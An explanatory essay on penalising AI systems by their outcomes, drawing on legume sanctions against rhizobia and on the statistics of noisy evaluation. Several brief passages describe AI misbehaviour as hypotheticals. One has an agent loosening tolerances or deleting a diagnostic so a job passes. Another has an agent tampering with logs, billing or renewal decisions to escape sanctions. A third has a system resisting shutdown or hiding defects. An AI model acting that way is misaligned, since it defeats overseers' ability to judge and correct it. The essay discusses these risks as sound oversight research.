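# Sanctioning AI Systems on Coarse Outcomes Instead of Evaluating Their Work

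## Penalising an AI system for its results rather than its methods

People who delegate work to an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually oversee it by reading the work, or following the reasoning behind it, and correcting mistakes. Under outcome-based sanctioning, someone instead waits to see what the work leads to, and the system, or the firm behind it, is penalised if the result is poor. Legumes do this to the bacteria in their roots, cutting resources to those that supply little nitrogen without inspecting how the bacteria work. The idea of treating AI systems the same way draws on biology, economics and law, and it becomes more appealing as AI systems produce more work than people can check.

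Human supervision of AI agents (systems that take many steps towards a goal on their own) does not scale easily, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), because agents can act faster than a person can review or work outside the reviewer's expertise. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, warns that AI may also produce more than people can realistically review, and that reviewers get tired, hurried and too trusting of the machine. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise more AI work with limited human judgement, for instance by having AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production,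 and no literature on extending human review to output on the scale of automated AI research.

Many users have already stopped reading the work their AI agents produce. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe in *How to Count AIs* that most software engineers let an agent finish the job however it sees fit and step in only if the end result is unsatisfactory. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) describe the same attitude in *Teaming Up with AI* among users of Gas Town, a framework for running a fleet of coding agents. These users don't intend to read the code line by line, but they still expect it to do what they wanted.

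An investor in a fund faces a similar choice. She can read the analysts' notes, ask why the managers bought a particular stock and judge whether their argument is sound. This is process evaluation, which means judging the steps, reasoning or methods of the work instead of its result. It requires her to know nearly as much as the managers do. Or she can look at the annual return. The return is an outcome proxy, a measurable result that stands in for the benefit she wants, which is presumably a comfortable retirement. It is also a coarse signal, because it shows how much the fund made but not how or why. If she moves her money elsewhere in response to the return, she is imposing a sanction.

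A sanction here is any loss imposed on a system because of how it performed, such as a penalty in training, a withheld payment, reduced deployment or retirement, whether or not anyone intends it as punishment. Mohseni (2026) uses the word about as broadly in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, counting the loss of customers who leave an AI system along with the losses that monitors and developers inflict.

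One objection to this approach is that supervision has to happen while the agent is running. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues this on the grounds that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that thorough testing of many-step behaviour costs more than most deployers can afford. This is a strong argument against glancing at finished work, but a weaker one against sanctions on outcomes. An output is what the system hands over, such as a software patch, while the outcome is what happens once someone installs it. A patch can look fine to a reviewer and still crash the billing system, and a manager who cannot read code will notice the crash. But she will notice it only afterwards, so the objection still has some force. The DeepMind review makes a related point about aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where product testing never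 suffices without assurance about the process as well.

### Selection, learning and deterrence

A loss can change what AI systems do in three ways, and only deterrence requires anybody on the receiving end to understand it.

Selection changes the mix of systems in use without changing the individual systems. People retire the systems with bad results and make more copies of those with good ones. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this process with two kinds of system. A self-directed system puts everything into its own spread, while a helpful one gives up a fraction *c* of its spread to do something useful for people. People respond by cutting the spread of self-directed systems by a fraction π, through limits on deployment, computing power or further training. If an unhindered system leaves *m* copies in each generation and people never misjudge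 a system, a helpful system leaves *m*(1 − *c*) copies and a self-directed one leaves *m*(1 − π). Helpful systems therefore make up a growing share whenever π is greater than *c*, even if the systems have no information about the penalty.

Mohseni allows for detection that sometimes fails. If monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction σ of its resources, such variants spread whenever σ*q* is smaller than the share of resources that aligned variants leave to people. If that share is a tenth and monitors catch half of the misaligned variants, the penalty must take at least a fifth of a caught variant's resources to stop them from spreading.

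Selection can also be very slow, because it works only on the systems that already exist. Lo and Zhao calculate that a better type that starts out rare will take, on average, at least log(1/*z*)/*d* generations to overtake a worse one, where *z* is the better type's starting number as a fraction of the worse type's and *d* is its advantage in logarithmic growth per generation. With one good system for every hundred bad ones and an advantage of 0.05 (about 5% faster growth), the minimum is about 92 generations. These results are theoretical, and Lo and Zhao warn against reading their thresholds as forecasts.

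Learning changes the system itself. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard training method that Arbel and colleagues describe, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code that comes with tests. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to strengthen whatever produced a correct answer. This works whether or not the model has any notion of being penalised, but the model may not learn what the trainer intended. Arbel and colleagues compare it to a puppy scolded for urinating indoors, which may learn not to urinate in the living room but still do so in the bedroom.

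Learning can speed up adaptation. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare a population whose members have fixed behaviour with one whose members also learn and pass on what they learned. If good behaviour is rare at the start, the first population can take arbitrarily long to adapt because the few members that behave well have to multiply, a delay the second population avoids. Learning can also correct a designer's mistake. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that a flat prohibition guarantees that an action never happens but cannot adjust to evidence that the rule was wrong.

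A penalty deters an actor who foresees it and behaves differently to avoid it. The actor must therefore know about the penalty, connect it with the choice at hand and have something to lose. A company that owns an AI system clearly meets these conditions, but it is disputed whether the system itself does.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, says an incentive for an agent must be observable when the agent decides, depend on verified outcomes rather than the agent's own report, and change what the agent can do or what it gains. In 240 trials with two language models and 60 checkable tasks, Su found that mentioning incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in an earlier, larger test, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* They threatened five models, all now well out of date, with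 shutdown, a punch and a report to the human resources department, and offered tips of up to a trillion dollars. Overall scores barely changed across 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, with 25 attempts at each. Scores on single questions rose by up to 36 percentage points or fell by up to 35, and there was no way to tell beforehand which questions would shift.

These null results are weaker evidence than they look. Nobody was going to pay the trillion dollars, and by Su's own criteria a sentence in a prompt is not an incentive. Su did find that changing the resources agents actually received raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. But more computing power would help even an agent that was indifferent to reward, so this does not show deterrence either. The simulated town in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and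 Ewin, 2026) is closer to a real test. Sanctions there did not change the later behaviour of the sanctioned agents, though all the agents ran on Grok models and a prompt had started the main offender's misconduct.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), however, concludes from earlier experiments that language models do respond to contracts and to whether others can observe what they do. Arbel and colleagues argue that any competent goal-directed system will respond to a penalty that hinders its goals, provided the system finds out about the penalty while it is operating.

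DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, doubts that current systems meet those terms. An AI system has no career or professional standing to protect, and most have no lasting preferences about themselves. Updating a model after an accident is therefore engineering, and the prospect of the update did not restrain the model beforehand. He also doubts that anyone should try to change this, because a system that cared about its own continuation might resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its authority. For now, deterrence through the owner is better supported, and people can use selection and training to change the system itself.

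### Who bears the loss

"The AI system" is a loose description of a target, because it can mean a model (a set of weights), a deployed copy of that model with its own instructions and memory, the operator (the person or business that runs the copy), or the developer that trained the model. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models to speed up a home internet connection. Months later the police arrive because one or more of these agents has been using a defence contractor's network, but by then several of the agents no longer exist.

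Their article illustrates the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for Betty's misbehaviour and Betty does not care what happens to Anna, no punishment will deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, punishing only one does not help either, and the law has to treat the pair as a single agent. Copies of an AI model might resemble either pair, depending on whether they share goals.

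To deter, a sanction has to impose a loss on whoever holds the goals. To work through selection, it has to affect whatever people copy, so shutting down one deployed copy has no selective effect while the same weights remain on sale. Learning requires a change to the weights, and a fine on the operator produces one only if the operator or the developer responds by retraining. Easy copying also offers a way to evade sanctions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a scheme in which a misbehaving agent loses its registration and other agents refuse to deal with it, then raises the question of whether its operator may create a new one. If the operator can do so at no cost, the sanction imposes almost no loss on anyone.

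People can attach consequences to an AI system's results in four main ways, each of which affects a different party first. Training reward affects the model. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes penalties that cover the recent steps leading up to a bad outcome as well as the final act. Payment affects the operator or the developer, as when a customer pays for a working result instead of for the amount of text the model produced. Under billing by volume of text, a provider can profit by running a worse model because the customer cannot see which one is used. Su notes this flaw in describing contracts that Saig and colleagues designed to remove it.

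The broadest way to sanction an AI system is to change its deployment. Those who control deployment can narrow an agent's permissions, give it less computing power, send it fewer customers or retire it. Depending on how far they go, the loss falls on the copy, the model or the business. The legal sanctions listed in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) go further. They include disabling or deregistering agents that break the law, barring them from certain activities, confiscating their assets, and altering or destroying them. The paper adds that such sanctions are hard to design in practice.

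Liability, the duty to pay for harm done, falls on the developer or the deployer. According to DeBardeleben, it affects the model only indirectly, through those organisations' choices about deployment. Even this indirect effect can fail, since the responsible person may be abroad, bankrupt or impossible to find. To address this, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI systems, whose assets a court could seize. The AI systems would need those assets to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to protect them.

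### What an outcome signal has to be like

Each of these sanctions can work only as well as the signal that triggers it. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei notes that some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are far easier to check than to do. He thinks AI training works best on tasks with an objective answer that a grader can check quickly, in bulk and with little noise, and can score by degree as well as by pass or fail. Real-world results seldom meet these conditions. A sanction based on them works only if the signal is accurate, early and frequent enough, and hard to fake.

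The fund shows what can go wrong with the first three. Annual returns depend partly on luck, so an investor who leaves after every bad year will drop some good managers and keep some bad ones. Her misclassification rate is the share of good funds she penalises as bad, or of bad ones she passes as good. If she cares about her income at seventy, she won't know the real result until long after the managers have retired. Similarly, if a verdict on an AI model takes years, the model will often be out of use by then. She may have to rely on a surrogate, an early sign used in place of the late outcome. Some outcomes also hardly ever occur. A fund that sells insurance against market crashes can report steady profits for a decade, but she can learn very little from them about what a crash would do to the fund.

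Faking is the condition most specific to capable systems. DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent told to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could find the fault, but the job would also finish if it loosened the numerical tolerances or removed the diagnostic that was flagging the problem. Scoring the agent on finished jobs rewards all three equally, and the shortcuts are probably less work.

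Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it to select, train or pay. In comparing selection with learning, Lo and Zhao describe systems that search for improvements to themselves and score each attempt against a mistaken target. The scores keep rising while behaviour settles on the wrong target, and more search only makes this happen sooner. In their model, selection on what actually happens can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. A sanction on real results can therefore help even where a developer already trains on a score, provided the result is not just another score of the same kind.

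## How legumes penalise bacteria that deliver too little nitrogen

Peas, soybeans, clover and other legumes can grow in poor soil because bacteria supply them with nitrogen. Nitrogen gas makes up nearly four fifths of the air, but plants cannot use it directly. Rhizobia are soil bacteria that live in nodules, which are small swellings on legume roots. They turn the gas into ammonia, which the plant uses to make proteins. In exchange, the plant feeds the bacteria carbon compounds from photosynthesis. The conversion, known as nitrogen fixation, takes a lot of energy, so a bacterium that does less of it has more left for growing and reproducing.

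Most legumes house several strains of rhizobia, so a strain that fixes little or no nitrogen can live off a plant that the others keep healthy. If it were the only strain, it would weaken the plant it depends on. Biologists call such strains cheaters, though the word implies no intention. Each new plant picks up rhizobia from the soil rather than from its parent, and a strain can do well there whether or not its last host left any seeds. With nothing to stop them, cheaters would gradually replace the strains that fix more nitrogen. They also arise quickly. Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) note in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* that a plant usually has one generation a year, while bacteria can divide every few hours.

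Peas cannot keep cheaters out in the first place, because rhizobia begin to fix nitrogen only once they are inside a nodule, so there is no performance to measure at entry. Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, disabled a single gene that rhizobia need for fixation, then gave pea plants the altered strain and its parent in ratios of 1:10, 1:1 and 10:1. The plants formed an average of 183 nodules each, and the working strain's share of them matched its share of the mixture almost exactly. The slope relating the two percentages was 0.99, where 1 means no preference.

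Once the nodules had formed, though, those with the non-fixing strain grew to less than half the area of the others. The plant sanctions a nodule that delivers too little nitrogen by cutting its supply of oxygen and carbon. The nodule then stops growing, loses its pink colour and breaks down early. Its bacteria return to the soil when it dies, and a smaller, less well-fed population leaves fewer descendants to infect the next plant.

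Westhoek and colleagues argue that this later response is also more durable. A mutation in any of several genes can stop fixation, and a plant that screened bacteria at entry would need a way to recognise each such mutation. Responding to missing nitrogen protects the plant against all of them, including mutations that have not happened yet.

### Soybeans in argon

A non-fixing mutant is still a different strain, so it is not certain what the plant responds to. Biologists had already avoided this problem in soybeans in 2003 by using one normally cooperative strain throughout and changing only how much nitrogen it could deliver. They replaced the air around the roots with 80% argon, an inert gas, and 20% oxygen, leaving about 0.03% nitrogen. Rhizobia fix nitrogen at half their top speed when the gas around them contains about 3% nitrogen. By the usual formula for enzymes, their speed at a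 nitrogen concentration of *C* per cent is proportional to *C*/(*C* + 3). This gives 96% of top speed in air and 1% in the argon mixture, so the treatment cut fixation to about 1% of normal.

The researchers ran the comparison at three scales. The first trial compared whole plants, in 11 pairs, grown for three months with their roots in either air or argon. Rhizobia in air were more numerous in the nodules, on the roots and in the surrounding sand. On its own this proves little, because a plant without nitrogen is in poor health and has less to give any bacteria. The second trial removed that problem by dividing the roots of each of 12 plants between two chambers, one with air and one with argon, for five weeks. In the third, small chambers enclosed two nodules of equal size on the same plant for ten days, and the researchers repeated this six times.

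At every scale, preventing fixation cut the reproductive success of the rhizobia by about half. Bacteria from the nodules in air also survived better when the researchers later kept both groups in sterile sand for five months.

The researchers concluded that the plant was probably penalising the bacteria by restricting their oxygen. Within 48 hours, the single nodules in argon had less oxygen inside them and had become less permeable to it. If the plant had only sent them less sugar, the bacteria would have respired less and oxygen would have built up. It was also unlikely that the bacteria were simply short of nitrogen for their own growth. The researchers estimated that even 1% of normal fixation would have let the rhizobia quadruple their numbers in the ten days of the trial.

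These bacteria belonged to a strain that normally fixes plenty of nitrogen, but the plants penalised them after the experimenters took away the nitrogen gas they needed. In *Medicago truncatula*, a small relative of alfalfa, the failure can even originate in the plant. In *Diverse triggers, common outcome*, Pál, Lima and colleagues (2025) examined five plant mutants whose nodules fail to fix nitrogen, each because of a different genetic defect, and found similar signs of premature ageing in the nodules of all five. A plant loses little by ignoring the cause, since a nodule that supplies nothing is not worth feeding whatever the reason. A company that retires an AI model over failures caused by bad input data also ignores the cause, but it may lose a good model and will still have the bad data.

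Cutting fixation to almost nothing shows only how plants treat complete failure. In *Measured sanctions*, Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006) adjusted the nitrogen concentration so that rhizobia fixed about 1, 17, 33, 50 or 100% of their potential. The more the bacteria fixed, the better they reproduced. If plants penalised only total failure, a strain could fix slightly less nitrogen and use the resources it saved to reproduce. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020) explain in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* that sanctions have to detect even small shortfalls if those shortfalls benefit the bacteria.

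However, the relationship can be weak. *Lotus japonicus alters in planta fitness of Mesorhizobium loti* compared three nearly identical strains on another legume and found that plants that grew better also had more rhizobia in each nodule. In a growth chamber, plant size accounted for only 18 to 23% of the variation in bacterial numbers, and in a greenhouse the relationship was not statistically significant. Each plant had only one strain, so the bigger plants may have had more carbon to supply to their nodules.

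### Peas penalise a mediocre strain when a better one is present

Most rhizobia in the field provide a moderate amount of nitrogen, so a plant that cut off every mediocre nodule could end up with none. Peas avoid this through conditional sanctioning, in which they penalise a partner only when a better one is available.

Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, using three strains that were genetically identical apart from their ability to fix nitrogen. One fixed nitrogen normally, one fixed about 30% as much, and one fixed none. Each plant received two of the three strains in equal numbers, with fluorescent tags to show which strain was in which nodule. After 28 days the researchers took the five largest nodules of each type from 17 plants, 170 in all, crushed them and ran the contents through a flow cytometer,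 which counts and sizes cells one by one.

The intermediate strain is the informative one, because its output per nodule was mediocre whichever strain was its neighbour. When its neighbour was the effective strain, its nodules held about 4.3 million fewer nitrogen-fixing cells than when its neighbour fixed nothing. Under the microscope, its penalised nodules looked normal at 28 days, but by 35 days the plant cells inside had lost their round shape, while most cells in the unpenalised nodules were still round. For the effective strain and the non-fixing strain, the number of nitrogen-fixing cells did not depend on the neighbour, as expected if the effective strain is always the better of a pair and the non-fixing strain always the worse.

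One of the team's measurements seems to contradict this account, because the number of bacteria able to reproduce had not fallen in the penalised nodules. Nodules of the non-fixing strain even held more of them than healthy nodules did. Pea nodules contain two populations of the same strain. Some bacteria swell into bacteroids, which fix nitrogen but can never reproduce or return to free life. The rest stay small and undifferentiated, and can reproduce and escape into the soil. At 28 days the shortage of carbon had reduced the number of bacteroids, while the reproductive bacteria had only shrunk, which is a sign of starvation. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the reproductive bacteria may have been living on the remains of dying bacteroids.

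The penalty reached the reproductive cells later, and earlier work in the same laboratory had found that their numbers in penalised nodules had collapsed by 56 days. Anyone who counted only these cells on day 28 would have concluded that bacteria benefit from delivering too little nitrogen. The same delay may explain a result that Westhoek and colleagues cite against the soybean findings, in which a non-fixing strain reproduced as well as its fixing parent in soybean nodules up to five weeks old. They say the best test would be to grow successive plants in the same soil and measure how fast the non-fixing strain disappears.

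In *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, Underwood and Poole (2026) split each plant's roots between two pots, with the effective strain in one and the intermediate strain in the other. The intermediate nodules were still smaller, by as much as when both strains shared both pots, so the plant must compare nodules across its whole root system. It can also distinguish fairly small differences in fixation. A third strain, which fixed about 67% as much nitrogen as the effective one, formed smaller nodules beside the effective strain than on its own. Beside the intermediate strain, which fixed 43% as much as the effective one in this experiment, the third strain's nodules were no smaller than on its own, but the intermediate strain's nodules were.

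Underwood and Poole suggest that the plant's overall nitrogen and carbon status may set a threshold, and that a nodule escapes penalty if its output exceeds that threshold, so the plant doesn't need to rank its nodules. The threshold would be high when good nodules are supplying plenty of nitrogen. They also consider a simpler account without any sanction, in which working nodules draw in more carbon because fixation uses it up. They reject this account as inconsistent with earlier experiments, and add that it would reward a strain that used carbon to multiply.

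*Managing Friends and Foes*, an experiment with more than 13,000 pea nodules, found that the size difference between fixing and non-fixing nodules was greater when the plant had an alternative strain. When each plant had only one strain, fixing nodules were 21% larger than non-fixing ones. When plants had both, fixing nodules were 35% larger than in single-strain plants and non-fixing nodules were 20% smaller, which made the fixing nodules roughly twice the size of the non-fixing ones.

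A moving threshold works less well against an intermediate strain that occupies most of the nodules. Underwood and Poole varied that strain's share of the mixture from 10% to 90%, and its nodules grew larger as it occupied more of them. When it dominated, its nodules were nearly as large as the effective strain's. The plant then cannot meet its needs from the few good nodules, so it has to keep feeding the mediocre ones. Underwood and Poole think this may be why sanctions have not eliminated poor strains in the wild.

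If the threshold depends on need, nitrogen from fertiliser should raise it. Kiers and colleagues found that adding nitrate made the sanctions on soybean rhizobia more severe. But *Nitrogen fertilization nullifies host sanctions against non-fixing rhizobia* (2025) compared *Lotus japonicus* plants given one of four nitrogen fertilisers with plants given none, and found that the fertilised plants no longer discriminated between the strains. They formed miniature nodules with few bacteria, whichever strain was inside. The doses matched levels that earlier work had shown to be best for growth without any rhizobia, so these plants needed neither strain. Perhaps a little extra nitrogen makes a legume's sanctions more severe and a lot makes it stop supporting rhizobia of either kind, but that is only a guess, and the two experiments used different species.

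### A species in which the evidence conflicts

Some experiments have found the opposite pattern, in which plants select among strains when the bacteria enter the roots but don't penalise them afterwards. *Stabilizing mechanisms in a legume-rhizobium mutualism* (2009) grew 12 families of *Medicago truncatula* with a mixture of three strains from the plant's native range, over three plant generations. Most of the plants formed more nodules with the more beneficial strains, and those strains became more common. The study found no evidence that the plants then penalised the worse strains by making their nodules smaller.

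Westhoek and colleagues point out that natural strains differ in many ways besides nitrogen fixation, such as how well they swim, attach to roots or poison their rivals. A good fixer may therefore occupy more nodules because it is also a good coloniser. This does not explain the absence of a sanction.

Chen and colleagues' work on the same species offers a possible explanation. They stopped fixation with a bacterial mutation in some plants and with argon in others, and gave a third group a heavy dose of fertiliser. Nodule length fell only slightly, but the colour changed obviously because the nodules had lost much of their leghaemoglobin, the pink protein that carries oxygen to the bacteria. In the nodules with mutant bacteria, the plant was storing carbon as starch instead of passing it on as usual. Measuring nodule size alone could have missed most of these changes. *Genetic variation in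 host selectivity* (2026) further complicates the use of size. Two *Medicago* hosts both had more of the beneficial strains in their large nodules, but the host with larger and more variable nodules, which might look stricter, was less effective at concentrating those strains there.

Chen and colleagues also found that the plant does more than withhold supplies. Healthy nodules suppress the plant's defences against infection, but in the penalised nodules those defences returned, including enzymes that build tough cell walls and proteins that plants normally produce against disease. Even so, most of the bacteria appeared to be alive after three weeks. They made less of the machinery for fixation and more of the proteins that free-living rhizobia use for movement and cell division. The sanction in this species therefore looks more like both partners ending the symbiosis than like the plant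 killing the bacteria. How the plant senses that nitrogen is missing remains unknown, though Chen and colleagues think it probably responds to the compounds it first makes from ammonia.

### Why nitrogen is hard to fake

Nitrogen is a good signal mainly because the plant uses it in its leaves and seeds. The quantity that triggers the sanction is therefore much closer to the plant's benefit than an annual return is to an investor's.

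The signal is also local and continuous. A nodule usually contains the descendants of a single bacterium, so a shortfall can usually be traced to one strain. When two strains share a nodule, peas penalise the whole nodule. Nodules supply ammonia for weeks, and the soybean nodules responded within two days when the supply was interrupted.

Above all, nitrogen is hard to fake. A strain could only pass off another substance as ammonia if the plant could use it as ammonia, and then the plant's need would be met anyway. The signals that rhizobia use to enter the root are much easier to imitate. Chen and colleagues point out that non-fixing bacteria can acquire them by picking up the right plasmid, a piece of DNA that passes between bacteria.

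*An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes* (Denison and Muller, 2022) similarly distinguishes microbes that supply resources from microbes that supply information. Some of the latter make plant hormones or interfere with them, and may help the plant by changing how it grows. Hormones work at such low concentrations that making them takes almost no resources, so a microbe can produce them whether or not they benefit the plant. For instance, it can stimulate the growth of nearby roots, using resources that the plant would otherwise have put into seeds.

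Even nitrogen delivered is an imperfect measure, because it leaves out how much carbon the bacteria use. Denison and Muller stress that two strains can deliver the same amount of nitrogen while taking different amounts of carbon from the plant. When researchers disabled bacterial genes that divert carbon into storage, the nodules fixed more nitrogen per unit of carbon. A plant that responded only to nitrogen delivered would treat an efficient strain the same as a wasteful one.

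Most of the known ways rhizobia evade the sanction act on the plant's response rather than on the nitrogen signal. Some strains make rhizobitoxine, which blocks the plant's production of ethylene, a hormone that restricts nodule formation. According to *Ethylene and 1-Aminocyclopropane-1-carboxylate (ACC) in Plant–Bacterial Interactions*, a strain that makes rhizobitoxine accumulated 47% more of a storage fat. In *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions*, Denison, Ratcliff and colleagues (2007) likewise found that rhizobia that interfere with ethylene signalling gathered more resources in their nodules, and concluded that such chemical manipulation could break the link between a bacterium's success and its value to the plant.

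A more direct method uses an enzyme called HrrP. *Medicago* and its relatives produce small proteins that force rhizobia to turn into bacteroids, which fix nitrogen and leave no descendants, and HrrP cuts these proteins up. Benedict, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *A conserved rhizobial peptidase that interacts with host-derived symbiotic peptides*, report that about 10% of isolates in one group of rhizobia carry the gene for HrrP, and that earlier work had shown that it benefits the bacteria at the plant's expense. According to *Evolution of manipulative microbial behaviors in the rhizosphere*, such non-fixing rhizobia may deprive the plant of 12 to 28% of its leaf nitrogen.

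But HrrP may do less damage in nature than these figures suggest. *Negotiating mutualism* notes that its effect depends on the genes of both partners and some plants appear entirely resistant. *Antagonism within mutualism* describes a wild population in which 41 of 60 measured effects of the gene were neutral, 15 positive and only 4 negative. A gene that started as a means of escape can evidently be harmless, or even useful, in plants that have evolved alongside it.

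Plants can also become worse at sanctioning. *Impact of plant domestication on rhizosphere microbiome assembly and functions* describes a test of six soybean varieties from 60 years of breeding. When researchers grew them with a mix of effective and ineffective rhizobia, the newer varieties yielded less seed than the older ones and fell further short of what they could yield with effective rhizobia. A likely reason, according to *The Impacts of Domestication and Breeding on Nitrogen Fixation Symbiosis in Legumes*, is that breeders worked on nitrogen-rich soil. A plant that gets its nitrogen from fertiliser loses little by feeding ineffective bacteria, so selection doesn't remove the varieties that do so. Breeding for other traits may also have accidentally damaged the plants' ability to discriminate between rhizobia.

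This evidence is indirect because yield depends on many things besides sanctions. The domesticated peas in *Managing Friends and Foes* also still favoured nitrogen-fixing nodules much as wild peas did. Denison and Muller nevertheless think breeders should try to produce crops with stricter sanctions. To check whether the breeding worked, they suggest planting the same crop in plots that recently held different varieties and seeing whether it grows better where the stricter varieties had been.

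### How far the comparison with AI systems holds

The legume experiments show that a partner can effectively penalise poor work without understanding how the work is done. A soybean plant doesn't understand how bacteria fix nitrogen and can't correct the process, yet bacteria that fix less nitrogen leave fewer descendants. The penalty works only by selection, as it does in the models of AI populations under sanctions.

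The comparison also holds for when quality can be judged. Westhoek and colleagues expect sanctions to evolve wherever a species, like the pea, cannot judge its partners' quality in advance. They cite yucca plants, which drop flowers in which moths have laid too many eggs. Much of what people want to know about an AI system cannot be judged in advance either, because developers can test it only in conditions they have thought of. Responding to poor results would cover faults nobody had anticipated as well.

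Conditional sanctioning also has a counterpart in how firms treat AI systems. A firm will keep a mediocre system until a better one is on sale, and will then be quicker to drop it. The weakness that Underwood and Poole found should apply to AI too. If most of the available systems share a fault, customers who depend on them cannot penalise it without harming themselves, so a fault that is common enough goes unpunished. Outcome sanctions on AI would then work only if customers had real alternatives, and several products built on one underlying model would not count.

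The comparison is weakest for the nitrogen itself, because few AI services deliver a benefit nearly as direct. A system that controls a building's heating can do so by lowering the electricity bill. Far more often, the customer receives a report, a program or advice whose value she has to estimate, and the system can influence that estimate without improving the work. Like rhizobia that block ethylene, an AI agent with access to the logs, the billing system or the people who decide on its renewal could also interfere with the response to its results without changing the results themselves.

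Plants also have the advantage of dividing the work among separate nodules. A pea plant with 183 nodules is running 183 small trials at once, and it loses some carbon when one fails. An AI system may share a whole department's work with other software and human staff, so a bad quarter doesn't show which of them caused it, and a single failure may do more damage than any later penalty can make up for. The penalty in a nodule also automatically reduces reproduction, because starved bacteria multiply less, whereas people have to create that connection for AI systems.

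Finally, the plant's sanctions evolved over a very large number of generations. Plants that were too lenient fed cheaters, plants that were too harsh went short of nitrogen, and both left fewer seeds. This selection set the penalty's strength, speed and sensitivity to small shortfalls, and the soybean varieties suggest that these settings can drift when selection weakens. People who sanction AI systems have to choose all of these settings themselves, with few trials to learn from. A capable AI system can also search deliberately for ways around the sanctions, whereas rhizobia find them by random mutation.

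## Noisy outcomes and how strong a penalty can be

A root nodule delivers nitrogen for weeks, so one bad day hardly affects the total. A company that judges an AI system by its results may have only a few dozen, some of them good or bad by luck. The number of results determines how often the company penalises the wrong system, and that error rate limits how severe a penalty can be without becoming counterproductive.

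Suppose a company is trying out AI systems that handle customers' complaints. Good systems resolve 90% of complaints and bad ones 80%, and the company drops any system that resolves fewer than 85%. If the complaints are independent of one another, the share a system resolves out of *n* varies around its true rate *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). After 25 complaints this is 6 percentage points for a good system and 8 for a bad one. The cut-off is only 5 points from either true rate, so ordinary luck often carries a system across it. Approximating the variation with a normal distribution, the bell curve, gives these misclassification rates:

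| Complaints handled | Good systems dropped | Bad systems kept |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 27% |
| 100 | 5% | 11% |
| 400 | under 0.1% | 0.6% |

The approximation is rough for 25 complaints, because a system can resolve 21 or 22 of them but not 21.25. The exact figures are 24% and 23%.

The harm these errors do depends on what share of systems are bad. If one in ten is bad, then of every 100 systems tested, the 25-complaint test flags about 7 bad ones and about 18 good ones, so roughly seven in ten of the systems the company drops are good. With a 100-complaint test, about a third of the dropped systems are good.

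Moving the cut-off lowers one error rate and raises the other. With a cut-off of 80% and 25 complaints, the company would drop only 5% of the good systems but keep half of the bad ones. To lower both rates, it needs more results, and halving the difference between the systems roughly quadruples the number needed. Telling a 90% system from an 88% one with error rates of 5 or 6% takes about 2,500 complaints.

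### Why many copies give few independent results

These calculations assume that every result is independent, which is false if an evaluator runs the same tasks repeatedly. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates the variance of the average success rate into two parts. If the evaluator draws *M* tasks at random and runs each one *N* times, the variance is (*t* + *w*/*N*)/*M*, where *t* is the variance in success rates between tasks and *w* is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. More runs per task reduce only the part that comes from *w*.

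In one of their examples, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. With one attempt at each of 25 tasks, the standard deviation of its average score is 9.5 percentage points. Unlimited attempts at the same 25 tasks would reduce this only to 5.2 points, while a single attempt at each of 100 tasks reduces it to 4.8. The remaining 5.2 points matter if the evaluator wants to know how the agent will do on other tasks, but an evaluator interested only in those 25 could eventually remove all the uncertainty by repeating them.

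Statisticians measure how alike the results within a group are with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 for unrelated results and 1 for identical ones. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains that, for repeated runs, this is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. A group of *k* results with a correlation of ρ is worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent results. In *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, a GPT model and a Claude model each attempted 20 problems three times. Their correlations were 0.45 and 0.55, so the GPT model's 60 results were worth about 32 independent ones and the Claude model's 60 were worth about 29.

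The same formula applies to copies of one model working at the same time. A thousand copies may all depend on one data feed, and a fault in it would spoil all their results. With a correlation of just 0.05, the thousand results give about as much information as 20 independent ones, and adding more copies can never raise that number above 20. If the hundred complaints in the example had the same correlation, the company would drop about 25% of good systems instead of 5%, and keep about 30% of bad ones instead of 11%. Copies can also fail together because of a weakness in the model itself rather than bad luck, and a company judging the model wants to find that weakness. It will show most clearly if the copies work on different tasks under different conditions.

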